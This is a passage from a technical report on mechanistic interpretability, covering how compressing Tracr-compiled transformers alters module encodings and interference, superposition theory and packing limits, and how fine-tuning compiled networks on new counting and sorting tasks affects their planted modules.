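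The encoding that MLP 1 writes can change even though MLP 1's weights are frozen. One way is through $W$ (worked out here). Suppose the rows of $W$ for the different places all point along one direction $u$ and differ only in length, so that the row for place $k$ is $c_k u$. Then even if MLP 1 still produces perfect one-hot vectors, the stream receives $c_k u$, which encodes the place by the single number $c_k$. Another way is through MLP 1's input. If interference shifts that input, the frozen layer applies the same function to a different value and writes something other than a clean one-hot vector. Both may happen at once.

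The layer loss penalizes this change, unlike the disappearance of the letter codes in `frac_prevs`, because `target_pos` is a layer's output. Training still converged on a solution that incurs the penalty, possibly because sharing one direction instead of using six saves a lot of space, though Lindner and colleagues don't test this explanation. Using a matching loss to preserve modules therefore discourages a new encoding but doesn't rule it out.

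There is a difficulty with the idea of a purely numerical `target_pos`, however. For each output position, the head in attention 2 has to pick the token whose place equals that position, and its attention score is linear in what it reads about a token. If all it could read were one number, the score would rise or fall steadily with that number. The head could then favor the token in the first place or the last, but never one in the middle. To pick a middle token it needs a second signal that curves. The stream does contain one, because the value $1/(1+w)$ that attention 1 computed is still there. The score $-w - 4/(1+w)$, for example, is highest at $w = 1$. The head's frozen weights don't read this value, so it could only arrive as interference. Alternatively, small remnants of the one-hot code could do the work, since Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 and would magnify them. (This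 argument is worked out here and does not come from the Tracr paper.)

So the compressed network may rely on interference that would count as error in the compiled model, or its encoding may be slightly more than one-dimensional. Lindner and colleagues write only that the network "seems to" use a numerical encoding, based on average layer outputs. Looking at single inputs, or at the rows of $W$ for `target_pos`, would test this more directly.

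### What survives and what does not

The five senses in which a module can survive come apart here even though no module's weights have changed.

| Sense of survival | `frac_prevs` | `sort_unique` |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | yes, down to about six dimensions | almost always |
| The component still computes its step | weights unchanged, some inputs blurred | weights unchanged, but the output of MLP 1 no longer matches the original |
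| The encoding is the same | mostly, for the variables the task needs | no, `target_pos` has changed |
| Later layers still use the value | likely but untested | likely but untested |
| Nothing else contributes | doubtful, because `is_x` and the token x overlap | unknown |

The last two rows require interchange interventions, but Lindner and colleagues compared only outputs and layer activations. The frozen weights don't establish that `is_x` alone controls the result of `frac_prevs`. The head's weights still select only `is_x` as the value to be averaged, but the head reads `is_x` through $WW^\top$, along with anything that overlaps it.

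Suppose, for illustration, that `is_x` reaches the head with a strength of 0.7 and the token dimension for x adds 0.3 through the overlap. The head then reads 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 at every x and 0 at every other letter, so the output is perfect. On the input "xacx", an experimenter replaces `is_x` at the last position with 0, its value for any other letter. According to the program, the final output should drop from 1/2 to 1/4. But the network still receives 0.3 from the token itself, so it returns 1.3/4, or 0.325. The output depends mostly on `is_x` but also directly on the token, and no test of ordinary accuracy could detect this.

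A larger bypass is possible in `sort_unique`. If an input contains every number in the vocabulary exactly once, a token's place in the sorted order depends only on the token itself, so the count of smaller tokens adds no information. Where the directions for tokens and places overlap, the second head could partly be sorting by token value. This shortcut fails on shorter inputs, where the place of a 3 depends on which smaller numbers are present, so the nearly perfect accuracy is some evidence against a complete bypass. Interchange interventions on short inputs would be a better test.

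Lindner and colleagues conclude from `sort_unique` that "the compiler's annotations no longer serve as the exact ground truth." They call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also an opportunity to learn how networks naturally represent a computation. The setback is limited because each step stays in the same component, so the labels still show which component handles it. However, the labels are no longer a reliable guide to the form of the values that pass between components. Someone who recomputes the encodings from $W$ can correct many of the labels, which would be much harder if the modules had changed.

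### Looser ways to compress

Lindner and colleagues mention three ways to give the compression more freedom: using a different projection at each layer, using separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, and training weights other than $W$. They note that more freedom might make the networks more realistic but less faithful to the original program. They kept the single shared matrix for simplicity. The three alternatives have quite different consequences, worked out here from the formulas.

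If each layer $k$ has its own matrix $W_k$, a variable that layer $k$ writes and layer $l$ reads passes through $W_k W_l^\top$, so each pair of layers has its own pattern of interference. A later layer could stop reading a variable it doesn't need, which would free space, but it could also pick up a variable that the compiler never connected to it. The experimenter would have to inspect a table of overlaps for each pair of layers instead of a single table.

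When the network uses a shared matrix $W$ for both writing and reading, the table $WW^\top$ is symmetric, so two dimensions interfere with each other equally, and their overlap can't exceed the stronger of their own signals. If the network instead reads with an unrelated matrix $R$, the table is $WR$ and neither constraint has to hold. Training could use this freedom to cancel interference more precisely. It could also cleanly swap two variables, which a shared matrix can mix but not swap, so that what one module writes as `is_x` reaches the next as something else.

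If the module weights are trained as well, nothing prevents a head from learning another head's step. Every sense of survival then has to be tested again, as after any fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues object that linear compression doesn't change the network's structure and leaves all-zero components in the final model. A matrix of zeros is indeed still all zeros after being multiplied by $W$. In `frac_prevs`, the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing before or after compression. The objection is weaker for the modules that do work. Multiplying by $W$ usually turns a matrix of mostly zeros into one of mostly nonzero numbers, so individual weights look more natural. But the rank of each matrix can't grow, and an interpretability tool that looks for the few active components would find them as easily as before.

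Idle components make a benchmark too easy, but for someone who wants to reason about planted modules, it helps that the compressed network has no new components to rule out.

### Later compressions of Tracr networks

Few researchers seem to have followed up these experiments. The public Tracr code does not include the program that learns $W$, so anyone repeating the work has to rewrite it. Only one clear successor seems to have appeared from 2024 to 2026, and it is about measuring superposition, not whether modules survive. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compiled one program that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it, each for inputs of up to five tokens drawn from the numbers 1 to 5.

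Unlike the original method, theirs sets negative entries to zero after expanding the stream back to its full size, so that a module reads $\mathrm{ReLU}(xWW^\top)$. This removes small negative interference but leaves positive interference unchanged. In the example of three codes 120 degrees apart, the reading 1, −½, −½ becomes exactly 1, 0, 0. They also weighted the layer loss by 1 and the output loss by 0.01, and stopped training as soon as accuracy reached 100 percent, or after 500 passes over the data.

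To count the variables in the compressed stream, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on it. This is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a larger learned list. If $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that belongs to feature $i$, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

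Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four has 97 percent of the activation and the others have 1 percent each, $F$ is about 1.2 (calculated here). When $F$ exceeds the number of dimensions, the network uses superposition by this definition.

The compiled reversal program has 45 dimensions, but Bereska and colleagues found only about 12 effective features in it, and about 10 in the sorting program. Transformers they trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features. As they compressed the reversal program, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and went no higher. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the number of dimensions, and performance got worse and eventually collapsed.

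Bereska and colleagues conclude that these tasks resist superposition, probably because the variables are not sparse. Superposition depends on most variables being inactive most of the time, and a program that reverses or sorts a sequence needs much the same variables on every input. This conclusion can be consistent with the overlapping position codes in `frac_prevs` because the two groups count different things. Lindner and colleagues compare the dimensions that the compiler labeled, some of which are redundant or unused. Bereska and colleagues use an autoencoder to find directions in the activations without the labels, and they give more active directions more weight. A stream of six dimensions can therefore hold overlapping codes for ten labeled dimensions and still have six effective features or fewer. Bereska and colleagues also did not test `frac_prevs`.

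Their result confirms the most basic finding of the original experiments, that Tracr uses far more dimensions than its programs need. It doesn't show whether the compressed sorting model keeps its one-hot `target_pos`. A heavier layer loss should discourage a new encoding, but Bereska and colleagues only counted features after the last MLP layer and did not examine how individual variables were stored. They describe the experiment as preliminary. They also generally advise comparing feature counts between networks rather than taking them literally, because the counts depend on how the autoencoder was set up. They take the counts for these two tasks somewhat more literally, because performance declined at the point where the count reached the number of dimensions.

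## How much compression separate modules can take

Fourteen variables cannot all have orthogonal directions in six dimensions, and a short calculation gives the minimum overlap. It is harder to determine how much overlap a module can tolerate, because that depends on what the module does with the values it reads. Some modules work almost perfectly up to a threshold and then fail completely, while others go wrong after tiny disturbances.

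### The least possible overlap

Suppose all $D$ variables keep their full strength, so that every row $w_i$ of the compression matrix $W$ has length 1. The table of overlaps $WW^\top$ then has ones on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to $D$. No more than $d$ of them can differ from zero, because the rank of the table is at most $d$. The squares of $d$ numbers with a fixed total have their smallest sum when the numbers are equal, here $D/d$ each, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least $D^2/d$. For a symmetric table, this is also the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the $D$ ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps:

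$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{D^2}{d} - D \;=\; \frac{D(D-d)}{d}$$

This is a form of the Welch bound, one of several lower limits on overlap in the theory of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys. For $D = 14$ and $d = 6$, the sizes for `frac_prevs`, the squared overlaps of the 182 ordered pairs add up to at least 18.7, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.32 (calculated here).

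A module that reads one variable therefore picks up about a third of the value of a typical other variable. If several others are active and their overlaps have random signs, the errors partly cancel, and $k$ variables with value 1 produce an error of roughly $0.32\sqrt{k}$. At one position of `frac_prevs`, up to five dimensions can be active: a position, a token, the constant 1 and the two numerical variables. A module that reads one of them also picks up the other four, which gives an error of about 0.64 on a signal of 1. A network that kept all 14 variables at full strength could hardly work, and the compressed network of Lindner and colleagues did not do so.

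A variable can also lose strength without disappearing. The sum of squared differences between the entries of $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix counts both lost signal and interference. It is at least $D - d$, which is 8 here. Dropping eight variables and keeping the other six intact gives exactly 8. Keeping all 14 in evenly spread directions, each with squared length 6/14, gives the same total (calculated here). If the variables are uncorrelated, average zero and vary equally, sharing and dropping therefore have the same squared-error loss.

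### Why sparse variables tolerate overlap

The bound on the root-mean-square overlap never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d}$, however many variables share the space. In 1,000 dimensions that limit is 0.032, and random directions come close to it. In a wide network, the error depends mainly on how many variables are active at once. In 1,000 dimensions, about 100 other variables would have to be active together to cause as much error as a single one causes in six dimensions (calculated here). Toy programs are an unusually hard case for compression because their streams are narrow and most of their variables have a value at every position.

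One-hot codes are easier to pack because only one code in a group, such as the five position codes, is active at a time, so a module receives interference from only one of them. The constant 1 always causes the same interference, so a bias can subtract it.

For an exact statement of what a module needs, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define an ε-linear representation. A feature $f_k$, which is 0 or 1, has one if there is a readout vector $r_k$ such that for every input $x$ with activations $a(x)$

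$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

A linear probe can find a variable in a compressed stream that the next module is unable to use. The probe needs only some gap between the variable's "on" and "off" cases, and that gap can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that when two features are separable only in this sense, there may be no MLP layer from which a linear readout can recover their AND.

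### An attention head that fails suddenly

Tracr's attention heads can tolerate a lot of interference with no visible effect. At a position that selects one token, the scores before multiplication by 100 are 1 for that token and ½ for BOS. If interference lowers the selected token's score by $e$ and raises BOS's score by $e$, the margin between them after multiplication is $100(0.5 - 2e)$, and BOS receives $1/(1+\exp(100(0.5-2e)))$ of the two tokens' combined attention. The other tokens' scores remain too low to matter.

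| Interference $e$ | Margin | Attention that leaks to BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | practically none |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.26 | −2 | 88% |
| 0.30 | −10 | 99.995% |

All figures in this paragraph were calculated for this report from Tracr's default settings. An experimenter who measures only accuracy cannot tell $e = 0$ from $e = 0.2$, although in the second case another 0.05 is enough to ruin the module. The threshold of 0.25 is lower than the typical overlap of 0.32, so one such overlap in each score breaks the head if the signs are unfavorable. If interference reaches only one of the two scores, the head still works with interference of up to 0.5.

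A head that averages over several tokens is much more sensitive to interference, because the selected tokens must have equal scores and the factor of 100 magnifies any difference between them. If interference makes one of two selected scores 0.01 higher than the other, the attention splits 73 to 27. An error that shifts both scores equally doesn't change the split, since the softmax depends only on differences. The head in `frac_prevs` averages over several positions and still works in six dimensions, which suggests that training produced directions whose errors are nearly equal across the selected positions. A smaller factor would make averaging less sensitive. With 10 in place of 100, the same 0.01 difference splits the attention about 52 to 48, but BOS then gets 0.7 percent even without interference (calculated here).

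MLP layers can have narrow tolerances too. In `sort_unique`, MLP 1 has to distinguish 1/3 from 1/4, the values for tokens with two and three smaller tokens, respectively. If the boundary between their buckets lies halfway, an error of 0.042 puts a token in the wrong place. So modules in the same program tolerate different amounts of interference, and the most sensitive one limits how far the rest can be compressed.

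### Packing many circuits into one network

Tracr's compression makes modules share the residual stream but leaves each with its own neurons. Several theorists have designed networks in which many small computations also share neurons, with known limits on the error.

Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features, where each feature is on or off and at most $s$ are on for any input. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer reads the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and three of them are also connected to feature 5. If features 1 and 5 are on and 2 is off, only those three fire,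 and the readout is 0.03 instead of 0.

If each input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$ for a fixed error and fixed $s$. This growth rate describes very large $m$. The proof uses on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For 1,000 features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about five million, ten times the number of neurons in the obvious method (calculated here with natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1).

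When one such layer feeds another, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer that reduces the interference. Up to logarithmic factors, a network of width $m^{2/3}s^2$ can then run a circuit with $m$ features per layer, at any depth polynomial in $m$, and fail on only a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. They also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND. A readout may therefore recover a variable that no later layer uses and no module was built to compute.

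Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. Many neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small one, and averaging over them removes most of the interference from other circuits. The number of circuits that fit then depends on how many weights the large network has rather than how many neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors in that design grow too quickly over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presents a corrected version for MLPs without a residual stream.

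In the corrected version, a network with $n$ neurons per layer holds $T$ circuits with $c$ neurons per layer each, and each input activates only $z$ circuits, far fewer than $T$. The derivation assumes that inactive circuits have zero activations and are unaffected by small disturbances, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Any two circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, and the assignment of circuit neurons to network neurons changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

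Errors in this design follow a detour. In layer 1, active circuits spill some signal into inactive ones. The weights of the inactive circuits are still there, and in layer 2 they carry the spilled signal back into the active circuits as noise. From layer 2 on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is on the order of

$$\frac{c}{n}\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 10$, for example, 100 circuits could have neurons of their own. If the network holds 200 circuits and two are active, the error is about 0.2 at layer 2, 0.4 at layer 5 and 0.6 at layer 10 (calculated here with the unknown constant set to 1). The error grows this slowly only because the flat part of the ReLU resets small disturbances in inactive neurons to zero. Without that, it would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{Tc/n}$ at every layer, or 32-fold over ten layers in this example.

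The largest possible $T$ is about $n^2/(z^2c^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, but the limit in practice is lower. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the framework with hand-coded weights that rotate two-dimensional inputs, and a comment on the post gives the working range as $T(c/n)^2$ below 0.004. The example with 200 circuits is outside this range, at 0.02. Within the range, packing fits more circuits than separate neurons would only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit (calculated here).

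A single compiled program benefits little from these designs, because all its modules run on every input. If $z = T$, the error at layer 2 is $Tc/n$, which is below 1 only if the network already has enough neurons to give every module its own. This is a rough guide, since the derivation assumes that $z$ is much smaller than $T$. The designs suit a network that holds many compiled programs and runs a few at a time. Bushnaq and Mendel suggest a more sophisticated Tracr that would pack circuits this way to make more realistic benchmarks.

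### A limit on any packing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, no design can do much better. The proof is a counting argument. An architecture that can put $m$ variables into any order needs different weights for each of the $m!$ orders, so its weights must hold at least about $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which grows as $m \log m$. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so with a constant number of bits per weight it can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, although it can store exponentially many.

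The limit applies to any architecture and activation function, and a slightly weaker form applies to networks that err on some inputs. Because the limit is on the number of bits, it also restricts quantization and pruning. Toy programs are far from reaching it. Specifying one of the 87 billion possible orders of fourteen variables takes only 37 bits (calculated here), so interference will break a small compiled network long before it runs short of bits.

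Adler and Shavit's own design for pairwise ANDs comes close to the limit and makes no errors. After each step, biases and ReLUs round every value back to exactly 0 or 1, so noise doesn't accumulate with depth. However, the size of the design grows exponentially with the number of active features. Similar rounding could protect one-hot variables in a compressed transformer, but it would be harder for a numerical variable such as `frac_prevs`, whose valid values lie close together.

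### Whether training finds such packings

A hand-built packing shows that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may still never reach them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a small network that seemed to have learned a packing. It had 50 neurons and had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. Without sharing, the best obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others. Each ignored function costs

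$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

so the average loss per function is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 functions much alike.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to interference in the residual stream. The network's target was $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with the residual stream meant to supply the $x$. The residual stream held the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Even with that much room, random directions are not exactly orthogonal, so the readout was $xWW^\top$ instead of $x$. The MLP could lower its loss by correcting part of that difference, whether or not it computed more than 50 functions.

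When Bhagat and colleagues removed the difference from the task, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they replaced it with random mixing of the inputs, the advantage returned and grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues also tested Braun and colleagues' suspicion that the residual stream merely helped training. They trained a network with mixing and then fine-tuned it without mixing, and its loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious strategy. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, though they did not fully work out what the network does.

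How many functions the network learned depended on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and compared squared error with the fourth power of the error, $L^4$. Under squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under $L^4$, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the obvious strategy had a loss about 28 times as high. The network also spread its error evenly under every other exponent they tried above 2, the lowest of which was 2.5.

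The exponent determines how much large errors count relative to small ones. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on 50 functions and none on the other 50, and a second makes an error of 0.7 on all 100. Their squared errors add up to 50 and 49, while the fourth powers add up to 50 and 24. Lindner and colleagues used squared error to match the layers of their compressed networks, so a higher exponent might preserve some variables that their training lost, but make readings of the others slightly worse.

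In the $L^4$ network, each function activates its own pattern of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the patterns of 10 to 12 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the patterns by transplanting one function's activations onto another's neurons. For every pair of patterns of equal length, the strongest output was that of the function whose neurons received the activations. Someone who knows the patterns can therefore tell the functions apart, but altering one neuron disturbs about 11 functions. Such functions are not separate modules by the strict test, which checks whether any other component affects the output.

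All of this concerns a single layer, where the worst errors cannot appear. In the corrected packing design, little noise enters the active circuits before layer 2. A co-author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports a preliminary experiment in which one-layer networks did not restrict circuits to small sets of neurons until she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the pairwise-AND task in a trained toy network, also reports dense circuits, whereas the theoretical designs generally rely on sparse weights. Real language models show some signs of error correction. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affect its output, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later perturbation experiments on large models.

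### Connections that nobody intended

When variables share dimensions, modules that should be independent become connected. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They multiplied the weights one component uses to write to the stream by the weights another uses to read from it. The product, called a virtual weight, is the direct effect of the first component on the second. The entries of $WW^\top$ have the same role in a compressed Tracr network.

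Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. One example involves the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest direct virtual weight to any output token makes "utions" more likely, a continuation that never occurs in the training text, so the weight only makes predictions worse.

To find interference weights, researchers measured how much each virtual weight changes the output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness, and whether the loss rises or falls without it. A virtual weight's size predicted neither well. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), from roughly 3.3. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, meaning that the loss rose without them. In the middle range, effectiveness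 could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

Even so, the pruned network was far from a set of separate modules. Writing out every connection turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of those in a random sample lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the units they chose to describe the network, and that other units would give sparser connections.

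The units are less of a problem in a compressed Tracr network, where the compiler's labels show which connections the program requires. An experimenter can treat every other connection as interference from the start, except in cases like `target_pos` where the encoding has changed. But low average effectiveness is not enough for a proof, because a connection that rarely matters on typical text can still push an attention head past its threshold on a rare input.

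The unwanted connections also cannot simply be deleted, because, as Turner and colleagues point out, removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the transformer's parameters. In a compressed Tracr network, changing the overlap between two variables means moving at least one of their directions, which generally changes its overlaps with other variables too. Anyone proving something about the compressed network therefore has to leave the interference in place and show that it stays within each module's tolerance.

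## Training a compiled transformer on a new task

Long before transformers existed, researchers built rules into neural networks and then trained the networks further. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes how to insert existing knowledge into a network, refine the network by training, and extract the refined knowledge. A rule such as "A is true if B and C are true" becomes a unit labeled A with strong connections from the units labeled B and C. Training then adjusts these connections, along with weak extra ones that the rules didn't call for.

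An extracted rule gets the name that its unit had before training, which is right only if the unit still stands for the same thing. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on the same kind of network, acknowledges that almost every extraction method assumes that "training does not significantly shift the meaning of units". Towell and Shavlik found in their tests that the extracted rules were about as accurate as the trained network, but this doesn't confirm the assumption. If training turned unit B into a detector for something else, an extraction method could still describe when B fires and how A uses it, so the rules would make correct predictions even though B's label was misleading.

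In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled two Tracr programs into transformers, trained each on a slightly different task, and inspected how the networks had changed. They conclude that, in general, fine-tuning rarely alters a network's capabilities and usually adds a small "wrapper" around them. The results from one compiled program partly support this, but those from the other mostly don't.

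### Two programs and a planted shortcut

Both compiled networks have three blocks, each with a single attention head followed by an MLP. The first program counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the new task is to count b. The second, the max identifier, returns the fifth largest letter in a string, ignoring repeats. Jain and colleagues treat a as the largest letter, so this is the fifth in alphabetical order. The new task is to return the letter at a different rank.

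The table shows where each step should sit, which we worked out from the published program code. It matches the blocks in Jain and colleagues' attention maps, although a few captions number the sorting block 1 instead of 0.

| Program | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| counting | MLP marks every a | head attends to the marked tokens, MLP turns the result into a count | head copies the count |
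| max identifier | head attends to all letters that come earlier in the alphabet, MLP counts them | MLP marks the letter with exactly four earlier ones | head reads the marked letter |

Each program can do its new task with one step changed. The counting program needs `tokens == "b"` in place of `tokens == "a"`, which affects only the MLP in block 0. The max identifier needs a different number in place of four, which affects only the MLP in block 1. A network could therefore learn either task perfectly and keep all its other planted modules, though the training loss doesn't favor this solution.

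Compiled weights are awkward to train because most of them are zero, which can cause sudden spikes in the gradient. Jain and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the weights, on a scale of 0.001, which was too small to reduce accuracy. They also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of an adaptive optimizer. Each run had 10,000 steps with 96 strings per step. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, rose to its maximum over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to about a hundredth of that. The maximum was 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the run.

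In the paper, fine-tuning means training at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining rate. A compiled network has no pretraining rate, and Jain and colleagues labeled their four rates from "very small" to "large" by general convention, so deciding which ones correspond to ordinary fine-tuning takes judgment.

Jain and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the training data. In a correlated string, the number of b's exceeds the number of a's by a constant $q$, so a network can get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding $q$. In correlated strings for the max identifier, the letters at the old and new ranks are a fixed distance apart in the alphabet. They varied the share of correlated strings in training from 0 to 1. They tested each network separately on correlated and uncorrelated strings, because only the uncorrelated ones show whether it relies on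 the shortcut.

A network that uses the shortcut computes $g \circ f$, where $f$ is the old skill and $g$ is a small added step such as $g(n) = n + q$. Jain and colleagues call an old skill strongly relevant if $g \circ f$ is correct on the whole new task, and weakly relevant if it is correct only on the training data. They call $g$ a wrapper when they can trace it to a few identifiable components. By these definitions, counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's. But a module can be more relevant than the program it belongs to. The head that attends to marked tokens is as useful for counting b's as for counting a's.

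### From counting a's to counting b's

The table gives the percentage of uncorrelated test strings for which the retrained network correctly counted the b's.

| Learning rate | No correlated strings | Half | 80% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 | – | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 39.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |

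(One cell is blank because all four counting results that Jain and colleagues print for it are identical to those for a rate of 0.001 and 80 percent, probably through a copying error.)

When every training string was correlated, the networks learned the shortcut at all four rates. They scored between 94 and 100 percent on correlated strings and almost zero on uncorrelated ones. Including uncorrelated strings in training helped only at the higher rates. When 90 percent of the training strings were correlated, a network was trained on about 96,000 uncorrelated ones (calculated here). That was enough for a perfect score at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.01 the network counted correctly only 39 percent of the time.

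After training at 0.01 without correlated strings, accuracy on the old task was 0.0 percent, but this follows from success on the new task and is not evidence about the planted modules. These networks receive a string with no instruction about which letter to count, and they return one number. A network that counts b's perfectly must therefore fail at counting a's, except on strings where the two counts are equal.

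The lower learning rates are more informative. After training at 0.001 without correlated strings, the network gave the number of a's for 25.7 percent of uncorrelated strings and the number of b's for 27.2 percent. At 0.0001, the figures were 10.6 and 28.7 percent. About half of the answers at 0.001, and at least 60 percent at 0.0001, matched neither count (calculated here). Both networks had started from a program that counted a's essentially without error, so even the smallest training steps disrupted the old behavior without producing the new one.

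### What the counting head attends to

The attention map of block 1 should show the head attending to the a's, but a quirk in the program code makes this visible at only one position. The code compares each token's mark, which is 1 for an a and 0 for anything else, with the position numbers. Position 1 therefore selects the a's, position 0 selects everything else, and later positions select nothing (this report's inference). One of the paper's captions says that the second token (position 1) attends to the a's, although the main text says that all tokens do. The evidence from these maps comes mainly from a single row.

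After training at a rate of 0.001, that row still shows attention to the a's and none to the b's, whether or not the training strings were correlated. After training at 0.01 without correlated strings, the head attends to b's, but Jain and colleagues note that it still attends to a's. Attention to b's declines as the share of correlated strings rises, and it almost disappears when all strings are correlated. At 0.1, training without correlated strings distorts the original pattern, but the pattern persists when all strings are correlated. Jain and colleagues found the same contrasts between 0.001 and 0.01 for three different input strings.

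This fits the accuracy results well. Networks that use the shortcut need the number of a's and attend to a's, and networks that have learned to count b's attend to b's. The attention maps are weaker evidence of which modules have changed. If training had rewritten only the MLP in block 0 so that it marks b's, the head in block 1 would attend to b's with its original weights. A new attention pattern can therefore come from a changed head or from an unchanged head with new input. Feeding the retrained head the original marks for a's would separate the two cases, but Jain and colleagues don't report any such interchange interventions.

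They also plotted the activations of the MLP layers. They report that at 0.001 and 0.01, activity for the letter a appears in a different output channel, and they take this as a sign that the old skill is still there. However, they don't specify what the channel is different from. If the activity has moved from its original channel, the variable has survived in a new location and the compiler's labels for it are out of date.

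### Removing a single weight

Jain and colleagues looked for the wrapper by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They measured the loss $L$ on the old task, counting a's, and gave each weight $w_i$ a score:

$$L(w_i \to 0) \;\approx\; L - w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The product on the right is the score. It estimates how much the loss would fall without that weight, so removing the highest-scoring weight should help the old task most.

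In networks trained on correlated strings, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The effect appeared after training at 0.001 and 0.01. It did not appear in control networks trained without correlated strings, so the search for such a weight doesn't succeed on every network. Jain and colleagues also checked that the pruned networks still gave a range of answers, so the gain didn't come from always returning one common count.

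This is their best evidence that most of the compiled mechanism survives in these networks. Setting one number to zero cannot build a mechanism for counting a's, so nearly all of it must already have been there. It may have been imperfect, though. Networks trained only on correlated strings counted a's correctly for 4 to 10 percent of uncorrelated strings, so after a gain of 60 percentage points they could still be wrong on up to about a third of them (calculated here).

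In the version that Jain and colleagues published in 2024, the plot labels appear to place one of these weights in the value matrix of block 1 and another in its key matrix. If the blocks are numbered from 0, as in the attention maps, both weights belong to the counting head. The "wrapper" would then be inside the module, although the word suggests an addition outside it.

A single key weight can produce such a shortcut. The case $q = 1$ is worked out here, but nobody has checked whether the trained network does this. As in `sort_unique`, the counting head turns $w$ selected tokens into $1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP converts this back to $w$. Suppose a new key weight makes the head attend to one more token in every string, such as the marker at the start. The head then outputs $1/(2+w)$, which the unchanged MLP converts to $w+1$. Removing the new weight restores the original count.

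In this example, the MLP still meets its original specification, but the head always behaves as if the string contained one extra a. For reasoning about the network, a changed module with a simple new specification may be nearly as useful as an intact one. However, a proof that relied on the head's old specification would be wrong, because that specification is now false.

The pruning result shows that the *change* is concentrated in very few weights, but not whether other components contribute. Testing whether only the planted head still counts the a's requires interventions on the components that should be idle.

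### Relearning the old task

Reverse fine-tuning means training a fine-tuned network on its original task again. Jain and colleagues argue that if the old behavior returns within a few steps, the fine-tuning didn't meaningfully alter the underlying skill. They used a lower learning rate for relearning than for fine-tuning, because a quick recovery is more impressive when the steps are small.

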